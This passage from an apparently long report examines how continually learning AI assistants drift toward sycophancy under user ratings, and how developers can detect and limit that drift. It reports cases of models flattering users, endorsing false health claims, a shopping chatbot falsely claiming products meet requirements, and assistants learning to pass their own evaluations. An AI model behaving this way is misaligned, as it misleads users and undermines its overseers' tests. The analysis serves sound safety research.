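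The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't reasoning its way to bad conclusions and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that fine-tuning on plain questions and answers may mainly change how a model responds when it answers directly. If so, reasoning might not mask drift in an assistant trained on feedback to replies it had reasoned about. Until someone tests that, developers should run every behavioural test both with and without reasoning, particularly because many products shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. *MONICA* (2025) describes a system for detecting sycophancy while a model is still reasoning, but such a check might have found little wrong with Kaplan's model.

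### Testing an assistant that keeps changing

An evaluation is valid only for the version tested, so an assistant that keeps learning needs repeated testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that these tests can become training data, so the assistant may learn to pass them. A developer can avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off, but outside evaluators don't have this option if they have access only to the live product.

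Automated tools such as Petri make frequent audits more practical because they can put a model through thousands of scenarios without a person writing each conversation. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that such audits will become harder once assistants carry months of memory. An auditor can invent a memory of the right size, but making each entry follow from earlier events is much harder. Auditing real versions of the assistant at regular intervals avoids this problem but is expensive. If the memory is text, auditors can at least read it. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants with memory accept a user's false facts, confirm memories they don't have, or always take the user's side.

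The developer also needs to know how small a change its tests can detect. Kaplan first asks an unchanged model the same questions twice, and any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. The next step is to train copies with known amounts of harmful material and find the smallest amount that the test detects. For the supplement, a developer could train copies in which believers supply 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the ratings. In Kaplan's study, thirty questions with six wordings each could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered well. In models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. A better grader would help much less, because most of the noise came from the models.

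Frequent updates also cause more false alarms. Suppose a developer releases a version every five hours, as Cursor did at its fastest, and checks all seven signs each time. If each sign gives a false alarm in 2% of checks, the developer will get between four and five false alarms a week on average. The developer could wait for a sign to persist over several versions before acting on it, but real drift would continue in the meantime.

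### Which signs come before harm

Concentrated feedback and the loss of critics can show up before the assistant changes, because they affect what it will learn next. These signs are also the weakest evidence of harm, because an unrepresentative group may still reward good answers. The believers' 72% share of the ratings is a problem only because they reward a false claim.

The profile-swap test, the list of false claims and the outside panel can detect a change only after training has made it. They can still prevent harm if the developer runs them before release. Human judgment can also help at that stage, as some testers' unease about the GPT-4o update might have. With live updates, users may already have received bad answers by the time the tests run, in which case the tests only confirm the harm.

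Vocabulary gave a late warning in the one well-documented case. OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblins in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked for a check on the word "goblin". The company traced them to the Nerdy personality only after launching GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when it found the root cause. No failing test had revealed the problem. Recruits to the UFO group picked up its jargon before they believed its teachings. An assistant might also adopt a group's words before its views, but nobody has tested that.

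Nobody has tested any of the seven signs on an assistant that drifted slowly under real users' ratings. Kaplan, like Nghiem and colleagues, fine-tuned models on harmful examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models that weren't learning. The goblins spread over several generations of models, but users' ratings didn't cause them.

The cause of a trend is hard to establish, even with a long record of real ratings. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations that could distort a user's judgment became more common over a year of Claude feedback, both overall and within the riskiest subjects. A change of subject therefore can't explain all of the rise, but a change in who gave feedback still might. A developer could test whether its updates caused such a rise by keeping a small, random share of users on the original release. If harmful conversations became more common with both versions,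 the users or their questions would have changed. If they became more common only with the updated version, the updates would be the likely cause.

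## Which safeguards limit drift, and what do they cost?

By the time a developer detects drift, the changed answers may already have reached users. Developers can also act on the causes of drift, though no single safeguard deals with all four: raters like answers that agree with them, enthusiasts' ratings carry extra weight, critics leave, and small changes add up over many updates.

### A fixed reference policy

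The simplest safeguard is to penalize each update for moving away from the original release. In the supplement example, with a reward gap of one unit, this held endorsement at 41%, while a moving reference let it reach 84% after five updates. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Roe and colleagues support the same conclusion. The safeguard also slows improvement, because the penalty holds back changes that everybody would welcome.

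A fixed reference preserves old errors too. Suppose the original release endorses the supplement 1% of the time, new trials then show that it works after all, and users start to reward the endorsement by one unit. Endorsement rises to 1.6% and stays there. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that, because people's preferences change, a continual alignment method has to weigh old preferences against new ones rather than treat everything old as equally worth keeping.

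The developer can avoid this problem by training the model directly on the new evidence and, after a full review, making that version the reference. Each change of reference allows further drift, so these changes should be rare.

A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum essay, suggests a stricter arrangement as a starting point for research, in which the updated model writes the reply but the original takes over once the two have diverged by a set amount. This would require running two models at once.

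### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out how large a penalty on agreement has to be to stop training from increasing it:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y)

λ(x) = the larger of 0 and (1 ÷ β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀)

As before, A is 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the reference policy's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If β is 0.5 and the reward is one unit for agreeing and none for correcting, m₁ is 1.65 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is one unit and endorsement stays at 30%. If m₀ is already larger than m₁, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more than the reference does, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

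The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that every reply either clearly agrees or clearly doesn't. The penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, so the developer must know which beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement reliably. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement unchanged. With that penalty, agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test either version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

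The penalty's weak point is detecting when a reply endorses the user's belief. An AI judge or a small classifier could do this, but users often only hint at what they believe, and a neutral reply can look much like a mild endorsement. Suppose the detector recognises 80% of endorsements and misses gentler ones such as "many people find it helpful". By the formula, after five updates with a moving reference, the assistant still endorses the supplement 63% of the time, mostly in ways the detector misses. With a fixed reference, it does so 33% of the time. Even a perfect penalty only stops agreement from growing, so an assistant that endorses the supplement 30% of the time at release will continue to do so at that rate.

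### Ratings given after the consequences are known

A user who rates advice immediately is partly rating how well they expect it to turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that could see product details the customer could not. When they trained it on ratings given right after the chat, it learned to falsely claim that products met requirements such as 8K resolution. The ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell.

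The researchers then trained another version on ratings given after a simulator had shown the rater what happened next, such as whether the product met the requirement. The chatbot's sales talk does not affect the simulated outcome, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes. Language models played the customers during training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
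|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the top row would think the two chatbots equally good. They differ greatly in the other rows, though the experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios in which the product either met the requirement or didn't. The method barely helped on a general test of sycophancy, where the score was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

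Health advice is harder to rate in hindsight because people often can't tell what caused an outcome. Migraine comes and goes, so someone who starts the supplement in a bad month will often feel better the next month whatever they take. They would sincerely credit the supplement and be wrong, even though they know their own headaches well. A simulator could draw on the trial results instead, but then the developer is relying on the simulator's answer being correct.

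Collecting real delayed ratings also takes time, and only some people will come back to give them. In coding, the delay may happen without being designed in. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor now gets most feedback within an hour, and they expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge finished work.

### Counting people instead of ratings

In the version of the supplement example with a hundred believers among a thousand users, the believers supply 85% of the ratings. Capping each user's influence, for instance by counting only one rating per person, reduces that share only slightly. If a believer has a 20% chance of rating each of five replies, about 67 of the hundred will rate at least one. Only 18 of the other 900 users will, so the believers still supply 79% of the ratings that count.

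A cap on each person's ratings works better against a few people who rate constantly. When ten organised members rated every reply, they supplied 72% of the ratings. A limit of one rating each would cut their share to 34%.

To give every person equal weight, the developer also has to account for users who gave no rating, which it can do by weighting each rating by the number of users it represents. Each of the 18 ratings from other users would then count fifty times as much as a believer's, and the believers' share of the total weight would fall from 85% to 10%, which is their share of the users. The table applies the formula for the trained policy with beta set to 0.5. The reference policy is the original release, which endorses the supplement 30% of the time.

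| How the developer counts | Believers' share | Endorsement after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating equally | 85% | 50% |
| At most one rating per person | 79% | 45% |
| Every person equally | 10% | 12.5% |
| Every account equally, with nine accounts per believer | 50% | 30% |

The last row shows how users could defeat the cap by opening nine accounts each. That would be a lot of trouble for a casual enthusiast but very little for someone with a script. Checking identities would make it harder, but would also reduce privacy and exclude people who won't or can't prove who they are. Even if nobody cheats, a cap requires some label that links each person's ratings.

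Reweighting also makes the data noisier. When 18 people represent 900, a careless rating from one of them counts fifty times. By a standard formula, the 118 weighted ratings carry about as much information as 22 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that the 18 resemble the 882 who gave no rating, which may not be true.

A 10% share may still be harmful. The single simulated user in Hillel and colleagues' experiments had about that much weight and still changed what the model told everyone, probably because nobody else was rating the invented facts. Equal weight also doesn't protect believers if the model can recognise them.

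### Raters who exaggerate

Raters may also exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can benefit a rater. Suppose reply A scores ½ on each of two qualities, while reply B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One rater cares only about the first quality, and the other cares only about the second. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality, A's total drops to ½ and B wins. The first rater's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

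A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strictly strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. This limit comes from an old result about voting, that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

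One compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each quality. Exaggeration then no longer helps, because a rater who is already above the median can't move it by going higher. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. A small incentive to misreport remains, but it shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

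The method is supported by proofs but not by experiments. It assumes that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of known qualities, that the available policies can reach any combination of those qualities, and that the raters represent the population. It also needs many comparisons from each rater. Under the published error bound, if the number of raters doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error the same. Most users in the supplement example rate nothing, so the method suits a paid panel much better than a feedback button.

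Sincere believers could still reward a false claim. If everyone were counted, the median would ignore these believers because they are a minority, but it would also ignore a minority with a legitimate need.

### Asking people who don't rate

An outside panel is meant to limit an assistant's drift toward the users who reward it most, much as converts found it easier to say no to a group when they kept close ties outside it. Panel members, chosen to represent all users, compare replies from the new version and the original release without knowing which is which. With 400 independent comparisons, the result is accurate to within about five percentage points.

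Panel members would usually judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this helps, because people rating answers to their own questions may reward replies that match what they already believe. A panel would still contain people who share a common misconception, so on medical questions its members need to see the trial results or have a specialist among them.

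The panel's workload depends on how often the developer releases a new version. A developer that released one every five hours and wanted 400 comparisons for each would need more than 13,000 comparisons a week. It would be more practical to have the panel judge a weekly version and to hold back any version it rejects.

A more serious objection is that a panel imposes its members' values. On religion or diet, nine members might prefer a reply that the tenth finds insulting, and a majority vote would overrule people like the tenth every time. The developer also decides who counts as representative. Letting the panel block changes is safer than letting it set the assistant's views. It is also safer to publish the panel's verdicts by group, so that strong objections from a minority remain visible.

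Former users can supply some of the missing criticism. After a year in the supplement example, 772 other users and 46 believers have left, and believers give 95% of the ratings. If the developer asks everyone who left to compare the two answers, and 10% respond, the believers' share falls to 42%, counting each response as one rating. The survey has to show people the answers because most of them left for reasons unrelated to migraine and wouldn't mention it if asked why they left. Those who respond may also be the angriest.

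Quiet users are easier to ask for feedback before they stop using the assistant. Suppose the developer picks a hundred users at random, asks each for one comparison, and half of them answer. If believers are no more likely to answer than other users, about five of the fifty comparisons will come from believers. Mixing these comparisons with the unrequested ratings would still leave believers with about 63% of the total, so the developer would do better to train shared answers on the requested comparisons alone and treat unrequested ratings as bug reports. Frequent requests will annoy people, though, and make them click carelessly.

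### Testing and undoing updates

An update can do harm even if nothing in its training data looks harmful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and argues that the risk lies partly in fine-tuning itself. OpenAI similarly concluded after the GPT-4o episode that no launch should count as small.

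Testing each update limits drift only if the new version is compared with the original. If each version is allowed to endorse the supplement up to two points more often than the one before, and the developer releases a version every five hours, the endorsement rate could rise by nearly ten points a day without breaking the developer's rule. Tests also catch only the problems they were designed to detect, as Composer's needless questions showed.

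*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests checking earlier, by having a monitor review each reply and skipping the weight update for any it rejects. The paper predicts that this would reduce capability only slightly. The monitor would probably stop flagrant cases but let borderline ones through, as a similar filter did with simulated users.

If a bad version is released, the developer can restore an earlier one but loses any other improvements made since. If the ratings that caused the problem are still in the training data, the next version will learn the same thing again. Notes the assistant has saved about users also remain after the earlier version is restored.

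### Limits on memory

Memory is easier to control than weights if people can read it. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends storing what an assistant learns in plain language that people can edit or delete, and having the assistant look up notes in a way that shows reviewers which ones it used. The essay also describes work by Biddulph and Carroll that extends this to learning from ratings. A second model reads a batch of rated replies and rewrites the assistant's standing instructions without changing the weights. A reviewer would easily spot a new instruction to speak well of a supplement. The method doesn't yet perform as well as training the weights, and one set of instructions can't hold everything an assistant might learn.

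OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect. One response is to limit what the assistant may store. For example, it could record that a user takes a supplement daily but discard the conclusion that the supplement works for them.

Notes could also expire. If an assistant adds two notes a week and deletes each after twelve weeks, it never holds more than 24, and a remark somebody made on a bad day eventually disappears. The drawback is that users have to repeat themselves, which is dangerous with something like an allergy, so some notes need to be permanent. Expiry would do little about the believers, who mention the supplement so often that the assistant would write a new note almost as soon as the old one expired.

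Users may reasonably object to these safeguards. Many want an assistant that learns how they like to work and doesn't argue about settled choices, and a vegan shouldn't have to defend being vegan every time they want a recipe. An assistant can use memory to adapt its tone, format and goals to each person while still judging the evidence the same way for everyone. The line between preferences and evidence is not always clear, since one user may regard as fact what another regards as a matter of faith. Users who hold a disputed belief may even turn out to be right, so their reports should reach someone who can check them, which a thumbs-up doesn't achieve.

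### Repeated character training

Developers currently do safety training near the end, usually as one of the last steps before releasing a model. Continual learning removes the advantage of coming late, because the model then goes on to learn from users' feedback. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes giving the model a little character training before each daily release, so that the developer's values are again the last thing it learns.

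Character training fine-tunes a model toward a written set of traits. *Open Character Training* did this for eleven characters, partly using text in which the model reflects on itself, and found little or no loss of general ability. One of the characters was malevolent, so the method can strengthen harmful traits as well as good ones, depending on what the developer writes.

The forum essay bases its daily routine on a protocol from "Jackson et al. (2026)", which is most likely Cursor's account of Composer. That account describes frequent retraining and release but no character training, so the daily routine is a proposal, and Composer is a precedent only for its speed.

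Some evidence suggests that adding a small amount of safety data to training helps. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that further training removed many of the benefits of a model's early training in good values, and that mixing in 5% safety data recovered most of them. Yet Williams and colleagues found that even 75% safety data did little to reduce their therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, probably because users kept rewarding it. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, it is still an open problem whether a trained character survives reinforcement learning, the method most likely to carry users' approval into the weights.

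According to the abstract of the 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many alignment methods assume a model that stays fixed and don't suit one that keeps changing. Character training may also become less effective as the weights change, because it relies on the model connecting a word like "honest" with honest behaviour. And it can't correct a sincere mistake. If an assistant has come to represent the supplement internally as effective, training it to be honest will make it say that the supplement works.

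### A minimal combination

For a company that retrains a general assistant every few weeks, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. Use the original release as the reference policy, and replace it only after a full review.
2. Train shared answers on ratings requested from randomly chosen users, with equal weight for each person.
3. Have an outside panel compare every new version with the original, and let it block a release.
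4. Keep memories as readable text, without conclusions about disputed facts, and save old versions of the weights, the notes and the training data.

In the supplement example, the first two measures would lower endorsement from 30% to 12.5% and keep it there as long as users' preferences stayed the same. The panel would guard against errors that most raters share, if its members see the evidence. It should also judge replies written for users with a believer's profile, or it will miss an assistant that flatters only believers. The agreement penalty, hindsight ratings and character training could be added later, because each depends on something that may not be reliable yet, such as a detector or simulator.

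Nobody appears to have tested these measures together, and they could interfere with each other. Requested ratings will be scarce, which makes the reward model less accurate. A fixed reference limits the resulting damage but also slows any correction. The changes behind GPT-4o's flattery each looked beneficial alone. A developer could first try the combination on a small model with simulated users, a tenth of whom reward a false claim, and remove one safeguard at a time to see which ones make a difference.
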